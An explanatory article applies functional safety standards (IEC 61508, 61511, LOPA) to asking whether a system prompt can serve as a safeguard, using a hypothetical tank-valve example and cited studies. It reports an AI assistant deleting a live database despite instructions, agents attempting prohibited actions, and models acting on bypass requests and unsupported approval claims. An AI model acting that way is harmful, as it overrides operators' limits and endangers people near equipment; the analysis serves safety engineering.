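# Can prompts count as a safety control? Instruction-following judged by functional safety standards

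## What does functional safety require of a safeguard?

Functional safety is the branch of safety engineering that deals with equipment that must act to protect people, such as a pressure trip on a reactor, an emergency stop on a robot or an automatic brake on a train. Unlike a blast wall, which protects people just by being there, these devices must work correctly at the moment of danger, and engineers use the methods of functional safety to decide how far they can rely on that. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the central standard, IEC 61508. This seven-part standard, as Rausand explains in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, applies to safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts in any industry. Some industries have their own versions, including IEC 61511 for process plants such as refineries and chemical works, IEC 62061 for machinery, and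 a related grading scheme for cars.

Developers have begun to connect language models to equipment that can hurt people, and they often restrain the models with written instructions such as "never open the drain valve while the vessel is under pressure". In functional safety, "safeguard" has a fairly exact meaning, which includes a failure rate and much else, so an instruction can look like a safeguard without meeting the definition.

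### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

Suppose a control loop holds the pressure in a vessel, and that if the loop fails, the pressure climbs until the vessel bursts. Engineers first estimate how often this would happen with no protection. Under IEC 61511, they may not assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every eleven years (rounded here to ten), unless the company designs and runs its ordinary control system to the standard. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009), guidance that followed the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, states that this limit applies even if the system has a good track record.

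The company and its regulator must then decide how often they will accept a burst. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) defined tolerable risk as risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", so no measurement can settle it. But there are published criteria, such as a scale for catastrophic environmental harm reproduced in the Leadership Group's guidance. On that scale, anything below once in a million years is acceptable and anything above once in 10,000 years is not. Between those limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This example uses an assumed target of one burst in 50,000 years for the vessel.

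Going from one event in ten years to one in 50,000 years takes a risk reduction factor of 5,000. Existing equipment may already provide part of that. A spring-loaded relief valve that vents the vessel, for example, might fail on one demand in a hundred, where a demand is an occasion on which the protection has to act. The relief valve then supplies a factor of 100, and the engineers assign the remaining factor of 50 to a new safety function that shuts the inlet valve when pressure passes a set limit. This function's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails dangerously when needed, must be no more than 1 in 50, or 0.02. That puts it in safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest of four grades of dependability.

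How reliable the trip must be depends on details that are easy to leave out. Many relief valves sit between isolation valves, which maintenance crews close and sometimes forget to reopen. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reports that in several company studies the relief valves themselves failed on 0.1 to 2 per cent of demands, while crews had left an isolation valve shut in about 1 to 4 per cent of cases, even when it was tagged to stay open. An industry committee therefore told plants to assume a PFD of 0.1 for a relief valve with isolation valves until they can prove better or install something more reliable. With that figure, the relief valve reduces the risk by a factor of only 10, so the trip has to reduce it by a factor of 500, which requires a PFD of 0.002, or SIL 2. The trip is the same equipment in both versions, but its required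 reliability depends on the hazard and the other safeguards.

In *Concepts and Requirements*, a guide to IEC 61508, Lundteigen and Rausand divide a safety function like this one into three linked parts: sensors (here a pressure transmitter), a logic solver that decides, and final elements such as a shutdown valve. Before anyone calculates reliability, someone has to write down the range of pressures over which the function must work, how many seconds it has to act, and what should happen if the power fails or a sensor sends an impossible reading.

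The chain can fail dangerously, by leaving the inlet valve open while the pressure rises, or safely, by closing the valve when the pressure is normal. A safe failure interrupts production but doesn't cause a rupture. The SIL targets limit only dangerous failures.

### The target bands

IEC 61508 states its targets as a probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) for safeguards needed at most once a year, and as a frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH) for those needed more often or continuously.

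| Level | PFD, for demands up to once a year | Risk reduction factor | PFH, for more frequent or continuous demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour |

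Lundteigen and Rausand's guide gives both the PFD and PFH bands, and Rausand's lecture material gives the same figures. An older wording that he reproduces also limited the PFD column to equipment whose demands came no more than twice as often as its periodic tests. Process shutdowns are typically SIL 1 or SIL 2. SIL 3 is for last-in-line protection, such as isolating an oil well, and SIL 4 is rare outside fields like railway signalling.

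The columns describe roughly the same dependability at one demand a year, where a PFD of 0.1 means one missed demand in ten years and 10⁻⁵ failures per hour means roughly one failure in ten years. At other demand rates, the choice of column matters a great deal. A trip with a PFD of 0.01 that faces one demand a year will miss one demand in a century. If the demand came every hour, the same trip would miss one about every four days, which is too often for SIL 1.

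Quoting a band without its unit can therefore mislead. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes SIL 4 as requiring a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵. If that figure is per demand, it is ten times stricter than the real limit of 10⁻⁴, and probabilities below it fall below the SIL 4 band. If it is per hour, it is the ceiling for SIL 1. The paper's own measurements do not depend on the figure, but someone who borrowed it for a model would set the wrong target.

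### Random and systematic failure

For hardware, the PFD comes from wear. Transmitters corrode and valves stick, and although nobody can predict when a given valve will stick, records from many valves give a rate. Often the failure stays hidden until a demand arrives or a technician runs a test. If hidden dangerous failures occur at a rate λ and technicians test every T years, a device that fails will on average have been dead for half the interval by the time they find out. Hence the approximation that Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, gives for everyday use:

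PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

A valve with 0.02 hidden failures a year and an annual test has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.01. Testing every six months halves the PFD. These are random hardware failures, and engineers handle them with better parts, more frequent tests and duplication.

Suppose someone typed the wrong pressure limit into the specification. Every trip built to that specification will fail whenever the pressure is between the right limit and the wrong one. Testing the trip against the same specification will not reveal the error, and replacing the transmitter will not fix it. This is a systematic failure, which IEC defined as a failure with a deterministic link to a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the like. According to a note to the definition, the failure can be induced at will by simulating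 its cause. *SILs explained*, SOE's short primer for plant engineers, gives other examples, including software errors, electromagnetic interference that the design did not allow for, and maintenance mistakes. The part of safety integrity concerned with systematic failures usually cannot be quantified, according to the 2003 text.

Software does not wear out, so all of its failures are of the systematic kind. It may seem odd, then, to speak of a program's probability of failure. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains where the probability comes in. A fixed, deterministic program given the same input in the same state either fails or does not. What remains uncertain is which inputs make it fail, since nobody has tried them all, and which inputs will turn up in service. If P(x) is the share of demands that take the form x, and F(x) is 1 when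 the program fails dangerously on x and 0 when it does not, then

PFD = Σ P(x) × F(x)

summed over all possible demands. The P(x) terms make up the operational profile, the situations that a system meets in use and how often it meets them. One consequence is that the same program can have a PFD of 0.001 in one plant and 0.05 in the plant next door, because the second plant happens to produce more of the inputs that defeat it. To estimate the sum from a sample of test demands, Zhao adds, testers must draw them independently from the real profile, hold the configuration fixed, and have an accurate way of telling failures from successes.

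Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same input may get a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next. F(x) then becomes a probability between 0 and 1. The failure is still not a random hardware failure, because nothing has degraded and moving the model to a new computer would not change how it tends to respond.

### Why the number is only one part of a SIL

A standard needs more than a failure rate because wear is not the only problem. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that PFD and PFH mainly cover the hardware, while much of the danger in a software-heavy system comes from bad specifications, programming errors, and mistakes during installation and maintenance. IEC 61508 therefore attaches two other kinds of requirement to each SIL. Rules on architecture cap the SIL that a device may claim, based on its redundancy and the share of its failures that are harmless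 or detected, even if the calculated PFD would support a higher level. Rules on the development process govern how people specify, write, test, install and alter the system, and they become stricter as the SIL rises. The failure measure, the architecture and the process must all meet the claimed SIL, so a designer cannot offset careless software work with a low PFD.

The process rules follow what the standard calls the safety lifecycle, from the first study of hazards until the equipment is scrapped. Under the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, the team that assesses the system must include a senior competent person from outside the design project, and it must finish at least one assessment before the hazard is present, which in practice means before the plant starts up. Development tools need assessment too. The company must give each hardware and software component a unique identifier and keep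 unauthorised components out of service. It must also document, review and approve any change other than a like-for-like replacement.

After start-up, the owner still has to check whether dangerous failures and demands on the safeguard occur as often as the designers assumed. Lundteigen and Rausand therefore distinguish the SIL that the risk analysis requires, the SIL that the designers claim before installation, and the SIL that operating experience later demonstrates. The three can differ, and a product's certificate covers only the claimed SIL.

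### Which safeguards earn credit

The arithmetic for the pressure vessel was a small example of layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which process companies commonly use alongside IEC 61511 to decide how much each safeguard must reduce the risk. Several companies developed the method in the 1990s, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, published the textbook on it in 2001. Bridges and colleagues, two of whom originated the method, recall that it was partly a defense against some early company standards, which would have imposed a minimum SIL for a given consequence with little regard to the other protection in place. Engineers wanted a way to show that a plant already had enough protection.

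An analyst picks one accident scenario, estimates how often its initiating event occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the PFD of every safeguard that could stop the accident. For the vessel with a good relief valve, 0.1 a year × 0.01 × 0.02 gives 0.00002 a year, the company's target of one in 50,000. The result is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, and it is worthless if the calculation includes safeguards that should not count. LOPA therefore counts only independent protection layers, which are safeguards that work regardless of what caused the hazard and whether other safeguards have failed. Organisations word the conditions differently, but most of them concern independence, effectiveness, dependability and auditability.

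PFDs can be multiplied this way only if the safeguards are independent. Suppose a plant has two trips, each with a PFD of 0.01, and claims 0.0001 for the pair. If both depend on one logic solver that fails on one demand in a thousand, the pair's PFD is at least 0.001, ten times the claimed figure. A single fault that disables several safeguards together is called a common cause failure. Similarly, Bridges and colleagues have seen organisations split a single safety function into two on paper to get a lower PFD. A safeguard must also be independent of whatever caused the problem it responds to. A trip that reads the same transmitter as the control loop won't help if that transmitter has frozen at a normal reading.

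To be effective, a layer must be able to stop the accident by itself. Chambers, who assessed such studies for Britain's safety regulator, uses the shorthand "detect – think – do": the layer must notice the danger, decide what to do, and act in time. The Process Safety Leadership Group's fuel-storage guidance applies this to a high-level alarm on a petrol tank. Even with its own sensor, the alarm is only part of a layer, because something or someone must still decide on a response and shut off the flow. An analyst may count the alarm as an improvement to another layer but may not give it a PFD of its own.

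Dependability means that the layer achieves its claimed PFD in its actual operating conditions, and that its designers have dealt with both systematic and random failures. The most common abuse that Bridges and colleagues describe is copying a PFD from a handbook. A relief valve in acid does not have the same PFD as the same valve in clean gas. A site needs a written statistical case to claim a better PFD than the published figure, and twenty years of trouble-free running at one plant may not be enough evidence. For an ordinary control system that does not meet the standard, IEC 61511 caps the credit at a risk reduction factor of about ten, barely the bottom of SIL 1, however good the system's record.

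Auditability requires that someone be able to test the layer, record the result and show over the years that its performance has not drifted. Bridges and colleagues insist that a layer earns no credit if its owner does not maintain it well enough to deliver the stated value, and that a site's own bad test results override the handbook value. CCPS adds access security and management of change, which require knowing who can alter the safeguard and making sure that nobody does so casually.

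### What a system prompt is

A language model takes in text and produces more text, which the surrounding software may turn into a command to a valve, a vehicle or a database. The company that deploys the model usually places standing instructions before the user's input, stating what the assistant is for, how it should answer and which actions it must never take. These instructions, called the system prompt or system message, are the usual means of prompt-based steering, which shapes a model's behaviour through its input without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the surrounding software. Developers train many models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives system instructions priority over the user's, and both priority over text returned by tools, such as a web page or a maintenance log. Following this hierarchy is a learned tendency. The system prompt and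 the maintenance log reach the model as parts of one long input, and no separate mechanism ensures that the model keeps following the prompt as it reads the rest.

Prompt instructions appeal to deployers because they cost almost nothing, and an engineer can change one in a minute without retraining the model or releasing new code. They can also cover cases that are very hard to program. Ordinary code can refuse any command that would take a vessel above 40 bar, but it would be very hard to write code that could work out from a technician's rambling message that a colleague may still be inside the vessel. The instruction "do not start the mixer if anyone might be inside" takes one line, and a capable model will often apply it sensibly. Under functional safety standards, however, rewording a safeguard is a modification that people have to review and approve before it takes effect, so the speed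 of changing a prompt is a drawback as well as an advantage. Models also sometimes disobey plain prohibitions. Among the incidents that prompted their study, Rabanser and colleagues list an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

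## What would a prompt have to achieve to act as a safeguard?

In a hypothetical plant, operators type requests to a language model that can open the inlet valve of a mixing tank. The system prompt includes the sentence "Never open the inlet valve when the tank is more than 90 per cent full." A separate trip, with its own level switch, shuts off the supply upstream if the level gets too high. Engineers have already built similar interfaces. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) cites a system that lets a language model change settings on a spray-coating machine, with no safety check between the model and the controller. The paper's test commands include "Open inlet valve for filling", which a model should allow when the tank is 50 per cent full and refuse when it is 96 per cent full.

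### The tank in functional safety terms

SESKO's *Sähkötekninen sanasto* (2023), a Finnish draft of the machinery part of IEC's *International Electrotechnical Vocabulary (IEV)* (2024), defines a safety function as a function with a specified SIL that keeps a machine safe with respect to one particular hazardous event. An instruction without a reliability target therefore doesn't qualify, however sensible its wording. For the tank, the engineers might specify "keep the inlet valve closed while the level is above 90 per cent, whoever asks to open it", and then attach a reliability target.

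A demand is a request to open the valve while the tank is more than 90 per cent full. Engineers can leave out requests that would cause no harm even if the safety function did nothing, so there can be fewer demands than events that trigger the function. Suppose 30 requests a year arrive with the level above 90 per cent, but 20 come from operators who would have closed the valve again after a few litres. The demand rate is then 10 a year.

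Those ten may be a tiny part of the model's work. If operators ask for the valve 2,000 times a year, a model that opened it every time would be right in 99.5 per cent of cases and would still fail on every demand. Taukoor and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave models only the text of each command. One model allowed all 50 test cases and scored 34 per cent, while another refused all 50 and scored 66 per cent. The scores differed only because the set held more unsafe cases than safe ones, and neither model could tell the two apart. For the tank, the measure that matters is the share of hazardous requests on which the valve opens, not overall accuracy.

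Opening the valve on a hazardous request is a dangerous failure. The IEC definition of a dangerous failure also includes anything that makes the function less likely to work when needed, so an edit that weakens the instruction is a dangerous failure as soon as someone saves it, even if no hazardous request arrives for another month.

Refusing to open the valve at 50 per cent is a safe failure, though the plant loses some production. But the safe state is not always obvious. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) describes an Airbus A320 that landed fast on a very wet runway at Warsaw in 1993. The aircraft's control logic keeps the ground spoilers and reverse thrust from operating in flight, where they would be dangerous. They stayed inactive for about nine seconds after touchdown, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, killing two people. Similarly,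 if the tank's inlet also supplied cooling water to a reacting mixture, a needless refusal could be the dangerous failure. The rest of this example assumes that a closed valve is always safe.

The instruction also covers only one way an overflow can happen. An operator might properly open the valve at half full and then forget about it. Unless other software calls the model again as the level rises, the model will not run and the instruction will have no effect. This accident scenario needs a separate calculation.

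Even within its own scenario, the prompt cannot supply the whole function, because someone or something has to tell the model how full the tank is. Taukoor and colleagues prove that if a model receives the same command twice, once when the right answer is "allow" and once when it is "deny", and the input omits the machine's condition, it can average no more than one right answer. A model that always answers the same way gets exactly one right. If it answers at random and says "allow" with probability q, the expected number of right answers is also q + (1 − q) = 1.

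They then tested four open-weight models on 15 such pairs. Without the machine's condition, none of the models could reliably separate the cases, even when the input included the safety rules. With both the rules and the condition, the models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right. These were small models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of 2026, but missing information limits a model of any size. The safety function for the tank must therefore include the level transmitter, the software that copies its reading into the input, the model with its prompt, the software that turns the model's output into a command, and the valve. The reading must also be current. If the level is 88 per cent when the software takes the reading and 91 per cent when the valve moves, the model can follow its instruction perfectly and still open the valve on a tank that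 is too full.

### How an instruction acts on a model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token that could come next, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model computes its scores from an input that includes the system prompt, and the sentence about the inlet valve can act only by changing those scores. When the level reading is above 90 per cent, the sentence should lower the scores of tokens that would begin an "open valve" command and raise those of tokens that would begin a refusal. Since an exponential is never zero, the forbidden command keeps some probability, however small.

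Suppose, as a simplification, that the first token decides whether the model opens the valve or refuses, and that without the instruction it would open the valve 99 times in 100. To bring that down to 1 in 1,000, the instruction must shift the difference between the model's scores for opening and refusing by ln 99 + ln 999, or about 11.5. It must do so on nearly every hazardous request, including ones nobody has tried, and no part of the model enforces a minimum shift.

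Many deployments sharpen the probabilities or discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. On some inputs this reduces the chance of the forbidden command to exactly zero. But the software discards tokens according to the model's scores, so on an input where the model scores the command highly, the same setting can make the command certain. A developer could instead write code that removes the command from the model's options whenever the level is above 90 per cent. That code would be an action check, meaning ordinary program code or hardware outside the model that permits or blocks each proposed action by fixed rules. The code would work just as well if the prompt never mentioned the valve.

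*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) compares the two mechanisms in trials with groups of AI agents and finds no violations under either. Agents with a written constitution in their prompts attempted no prohibited actions in 384 episodes. Agents with an external guard that could stop an action before it took effect attempted prohibited actions in 51 of 384 episodes, and the guard stopped every one.

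A safety engineer can use the guard's result more easily, because its log shows demands on the safeguard in 51 episodes and a success each time. The clean record under the prompt doesn't, by itself, show how often the agents would have misbehaved without the constitution, so there is no count of demands from which to calculate a failure rate. Demands are easier to count in the tank example, because the hazardous requests come from operators and the plant can log them along with the level. It would be much harder to count the times a model might have opened the valve on its own initiative but didn't.

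### What kind of element is a prompt?

The standards apply different rules to specifications, software, configuration data and human procedures, so it matters which of these a prompt is. Read on its own, the sentence about the inlet valve is a requirement that belongs in a safety requirements specification. It would be incomplete there, because it doesn't say how recent the level reading must be or what to do if there is no reading. Normally, a designer builds something to carry out the specification, and testers check the result against it. With a prompt, nobody builds anything in between, so the same sentence serves as both the requirement and the means of meeting it.

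The sentence also looks something like application software, because it has a limit (90 per cent) and a condition. The IEC vocabulary describes application software in terms of logic sequences, limits and expressions that control inputs, outputs and decisions. But unlike a line of code, whose effect is fixed by the programming language, an English sentence has an effect that depends on the model that processes it. If the prompt is a program, the model runs it and has to meet the SIL too. The draft third edition of IEC 61508's definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), introduces terms for artificial intelligence under the heading of software technology classes, so the standard seems to be moving towards treating the model as software.

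A prompt classed as software would probably have to come from a rigorous development process and also meet a numerical target. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that the rigorous development techniques by which ordinary software achieves its SIL aren't enough for a learned model, because the model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Aviation also relies on a rigorous process for its software, and Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that the guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. For learned components, however, Pai expects authorities to require a numerical target in addition to the process.

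A prompt fits better in the category of configuration data. A trip's set point is configuration data, and like a prompt it is a short entry that an engineer can change without touching the program. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, says that configuration management for software and data in a safety system should prevent unauthorised changes, record each request and approval, let engineers rebuild earlier versions exactly, and ensure that the right items reach the running system. A plant could do all of this for a prompt with ordinary version-control tools. Zhao also lists the system prompt as part of the configuration that an assessment covers, along with the model's weights, token-sampling settings, filters and request routing.

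The analogy fails when someone changes the entry. If an engineer lowers a trip's set point from 90 to 85 per cent, the trip will act at 85 per cent, and nothing else about it will change. If the engineer edits the same number in a prompt, the model will probably start refusing at 85 per cent, but only testing can confirm this, and the edit may also affect how the model handles other requests. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning moved an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Configuration management would show which sentence was in force on a given day, but not how reliably the model followed it.

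One could also read the sentence as a written procedure that its reader is supposed to follow. This comparison raises the question of how operators earn credit, which needs a longer, separate discussion.

The model and its prompt function as part of the plant's normal control system. The IEC vocabulary defines a machine control system as one that responds to signals from the machine, the process or an operator and generates outputs that make the machine operate as desired, which is exactly what the model does. Ladkin explains that IEC 61508 separates the equipment under control (here the tank) from its control system and from the safety-related systems that reduce the remaining risk (here the level trip). The standard lets a company designate its control system as safety-related too, but the control system then has to meet the requirements for a safety-related system.

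Ladkin compares how two aircraft prevent reverse thrust in flight. The Boeing 767 uses a hydromechanical lock, while the Airbus A320 uses digital logic and signals that also serve other purposes. Ladkin calls the Boeing's lock a safety function, but prefers to say that the Airbus meets a safety requirement through the design of its logic. A physical lock can also fail. After a 767 crashed in Thailand in 1991 with reverse thrust deployed, tests showed that particles from brittle seals could jam a valve in the lock. But investigators could find that fault by examining the parts, and a designer could remove it.

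The tank's instruction is closer to the Airbus arrangement, except that the A320's logic follows explicit conditions that engineers can inspect. A prompt is therefore best described as a requirement, stored as configuration data, that influences one component of the normal control system. Only the whole chain from level transmitter to valve could perform a safety function, so any failure rate applies to that chain with a particular model and a particular prompt. Below, "the prompt's PFD" means the failure probability of that combination.

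### The probability of failure when answers vary

When a model samples its answers, each input in the PFD sum needs a failure probability in place of a plain pass or fail. Let P(x) be the share of hazardous requests that take the form x, and let q(x) be the probability that the model opens the valve when it receives x. Then

PFD = Σ P(x) × q(x)

summed over all the forms that a hazardous request can take. Here x means everything in the model's input, including the level reading and any earlier conversation. The table below works this out with invented figures.

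| Kind of hazardous request | Share of requests, P(x) | Chance that the valve opens, q(x) | Contribution to PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, level shown as a percentage | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.000095 |
| Operator insists that a supervisor has approved it | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.00009 |
| Level shown in litres, so the model must work out the percentage | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| All hazardous requests | 1 | | 0.0027 |

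One request in 200 uses litres, but these requests account for 93 per cent of the PFD. With ten hazardous requests a year, one in litres would turn up about once in 20 years, so staff could use the system for years and think it nearly perfect. If the plant then installed a new display that gave every level in litres, the PFD would rise to 0.5 with no change to the model or the prompt.

People also put the same request in different words. Zhao handles this by separating a demand d, such as "someone wants the valve open at 95 per cent", from the exact inputs that can express it. If K(x|d) is the share of demand d that arrives as input x, then

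PFD = Σ P(d) × Σ K(x|d) × q(x)

where the inner sum runs over the wordings of one demand and the outer sum over demands. An engineer who tests each demand in a single tidy wording measures one value of q(x) and leaves the rest of the inner sum unknown.

The engineers must also decide what counts as one demand, because an operator who is refused may ask again. If each attempt had an independent failure probability q, then n attempts would open the valve with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, so five attempts at 0.001 each would give about 0.005. Real attempts aren't independent, because earlier refusals usually stay in the conversation and may make another refusal more or less likely. It is safer to count the whole exchange as one demand, from the first attempt until the valve opens or the operator gives up. In the calculations below, "request" means this whole exchange.

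Such failures look random when the same input is repeated. If the request with litres is sent 100 times, the valve will open about 50 times, in no particular order. Some definitions of random failure seem to cover this. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, allows a random failure to depend on demands as well as on time, requires only that its rate or probability may be predictable, and gives human slips caused by tiredness or inattention as an example. Someone could argue that a sampled wrong answer is also a random failure, and that a prompt should therefore get a failure probability as a valve does.

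But when we compare different inputs, the failures in the invented table cluster around one feature. Anyone can cause them by sending an input in litres, and they will continue until someone changes the prompt, the model or the display. These are signs of a systematic failure, so a new server or more frequent tests would leave q(x) at 0.5.

Taukoor and colleagues' tests give some evidence that wrong answers repeat. They put each of their 50 cases to each model five times, at a low-randomness setting. When the models had the rules and the machine's condition, all five answers matched on 44 to 49 of the cases, depending on the model. The model that got no pair right gave five matching answers on 44 cases, so most of its mistakes must have repeated. But one model gave five matching answers on only 19 cases when it had the rules without the machine's condition.

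Turning off the randomness doesn't remove the failures. As Pai points out, a frozen model without randomness is systematically right or wrong on each input, like any other fixed program. In the simplest case, where one token determines the outcome, always taking the most likely token turns a q(x) of 0.4 into 0 and a q(x) of 0.6 into 1. Whether the PFD rises or falls depends on how the requests divide between those whose q(x) drops to 0 and those whose q(x) rises to 1.

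The sum also assumes that hazardous requests arrive in their usual mix. Someone who wants to flood the tank would look for the input with the highest q(x) and use it every time. The relevant figure would then be the 0.5 in the table rather than the PFD of 0.0027.

### Deriving the target

The layer of protection arithmetic used for the pressure vessel also gives the tank's target. Here the initiating event is a hazardous request, and the layers are the prompt, with failure probability p, and the trip. Assume 10 hazardous requests a year, a trip with a PFD of 0.01, and a company that will tolerate one overflow in 10,000 years:

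10 × p × 0.01 ≤ 0.0001

p ≤ 0.001

The model may therefore open the valve on at most one hazardous request in 1,000, which is a risk reduction factor of 1,000. At that rate, it would open the valve wrongly about once a century, and the trip would prevent 99 of every 100 resulting overflows. With the trip alone, the tank would overflow once every ten years. The invented PFD of 0.0027 in the table is nearly three times the limit, even though the model almost never fails on operators' usual requests.

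The general formula is

p ≤ tolerable overflows per year / (hazardous requests per year × PFD of the trip)

so the target moves in proportion to each of the other figures. A trip with a PFD of 0.001 would let the prompt fail on one request in 100. Ten times as many hazardous requests would tighten the limit to one in 10,000. A bund, which is a wall that contains spilled liquid, would not help at all, because it reduces the damage from an overflow and leaves the number of overflows unchanged. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, calls this mitigation, as opposed to prevention.

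As before, the layers must be independent of each other and of the initiating event. Suppose the plant used one level transmitter for both the trip and the reading in the model's input, and that this transmitter was stuck at 50 per cent during one in every 1,000 hazardous requests. The model would then receive a reading of half full and open the valve, and the trip would not activate. The tank would overflow once a century from this cause alone, 100 times the tolerable rate, even if the model always followed its instruction.

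A prompt is independent of the initiating event only if the hazardous request comes from outside the model, as it does in this example, where operators make the requests. If the model itself proposed filling the tank, it would be both the source of the danger and the protection against it, and the error that led to the proposal might also cause it to overlook the instruction.

One request in 1,000 is a fairly mild target by the standards of other industries. Pai derives a similar target for a camera system that recognises "No Entry" signs at airports and warns pilots who are about to taxi past one. The system only backs up the pilots, and losing the warning counts as a minor failure in the safety assessment. Even so, the system may miss a sign only 4 times in 10,000 flights, or 2 in 10,000 per sign, because an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight. The target for a single image is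 different again, because the system checks each sign in a series of 12 images and confirms it once enough of them show it. Similarly, a target for the tank applies to a complete request, so it isn't comparable with an error rate per token or per answer.

### From failures per request to failures per hour

With ten demands a year, the tank's function belongs in the SIL table's column for frequent demands, which uses dangerous failures per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, which gives the approximation

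dangerous failures per hour ≈ (hazardous requests per year / 8,760) × p

This assumes that the requests are spread evenly over the year and that their mix stays the same, and it counts each wrongly opened valve as one dangerous failure. SIL 1 requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and a function that fails more often does not qualify for any SIL. At 10 hazardous requests a year, the failure probability per request must therefore stay below 10⁻⁵ × 8,760 / 10, or about 0.9 per cent. The next table gives the limits for other demand rates and for SIL 2.

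| Hazardous requests | Highest failure probability for SIL 1 | Highest failure probability for SIL 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a year | 1 in 114 (0.9 per cent) | 1 in 1,140 |
| 1 a day | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 42,000 |
| 1 an hour | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 a day | 1 in 4.2 million (2.4 in 10 million) | 1 in 42 million |

The last row would apply if, say, a scheduling program asked for the valve every minute or two and relied on the model to refuse whenever the tank was nearly full. Refusal would then be a routine part of operation. With the same trip and the same tolerable overflow rate as before, the tank itself would need a failure probability of about 1 in 36 million.

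Choosing the wrong column can mislead in either direction. The tank's target of 1 in 1,000 at ten requests a year equals 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which is in SIL 1, close to SIL 2. In the PFD column, 0.001 is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, so someone using that column would impose much stricter design rules than the hazard warrants. A failure probability of 5 per cent falls within SIL 1 in the PFD column, but at ten requests a year it means about 6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which is too many for any SIL. Ladkin reports a complaint from the software engineer Martyn Thomas that a function that may fail once in 10,000 hours can still be critical and hard to build, yet the standard assigns it no level and so offers no guidance on how to develop it.

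Even if a prompt met the target of 1 in 1,000, IEC 61511 would limit the credit it could receive as part of an ordinary control system. If the analyst treats the prompt as a protection layer, the assumed failure probability can be no lower than 0.1, which gives one overflow a century. If the analyst instead treats a wrongly opened valve as a failure of the control system, the assumed failure rate can be no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour. With the trip in place, that gives one overflow in about 1,100 years. Both results fall short of one in 10,000 years. To claim 1 in 1,000, the plant would have to design and run the whole chain, including the model, as a safety system.

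## How much does a safety instruction reduce unsafe behaviour?

Several research groups have run language models without a safety instruction and with one, or with a weak instruction and a strong one, and counted how often the models did what was forbidden. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk reduction factor, which can be compared with the factor of 10 at which SIL 1 begins. A factor of 10 is a lenient standard for the mixing tank because it applies to demands that come at most once a year. The tank gets ten hazardous requests a year, and at that rate even SIL 1 requires fewer than one failure in 114 requests.

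The ratio measures only what the instruction adds. Suppose a model refuses half of all hazardous requests without the instruction and 95 per cent with it. Its failure rate falls from 50 to 5 per cent, a factor of 10. Crediting the model and its prompt together would give 1 divided by 0.05, or 20. The two figures are equal if the model always fails without the instruction, which is nearly true in many of these experiments.

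### Commands to industrial controllers

The experiment most similar to the tank example is by Taukoor and colleagues at Singapore Management University, who tested a safety instruction as well as running the paired tests used in that example. They gave Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, a typed command and a list of the machine's variables with their allowed ranges, and had it write the change that the controller should make. They entered each command twice, once without a safety instruction and once with an instruction to refuse out-of-range or otherwise unsafe actions. In the same instruction, they told the model that refusing a safe command was an error.

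| Kind of command | Commands | Actions proposed without the instruction | Actions proposed with it | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value outside the allowed range | 35 | 30 | 7 | 4.3 |
| Request to bypass a protection | 87 | 83 | 66 | 1.3 |
| Unsupported claim of approval | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless | 49 | 48 | 49 | |

The instruction clearly helped with out-of-range values and blocked no harmless commands. But the model still proposed an action for one in five out-of-range commands, twice the highest failure probability that SIL 1 allows. With the instruction added, 20 bypass requests that had previously produced an action no longer did, while 3 others produced one for the first time.

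The information in the model's input probably explains much of this pattern. The input included the allowed ranges, so the model could compare a requested value with a limit. But when an operator says that a supervisor has approved the change, nothing in the input confirms or refutes the claim. An instruction to disregard all such claims might work better, but Taukoor and colleagues don't report trying one.

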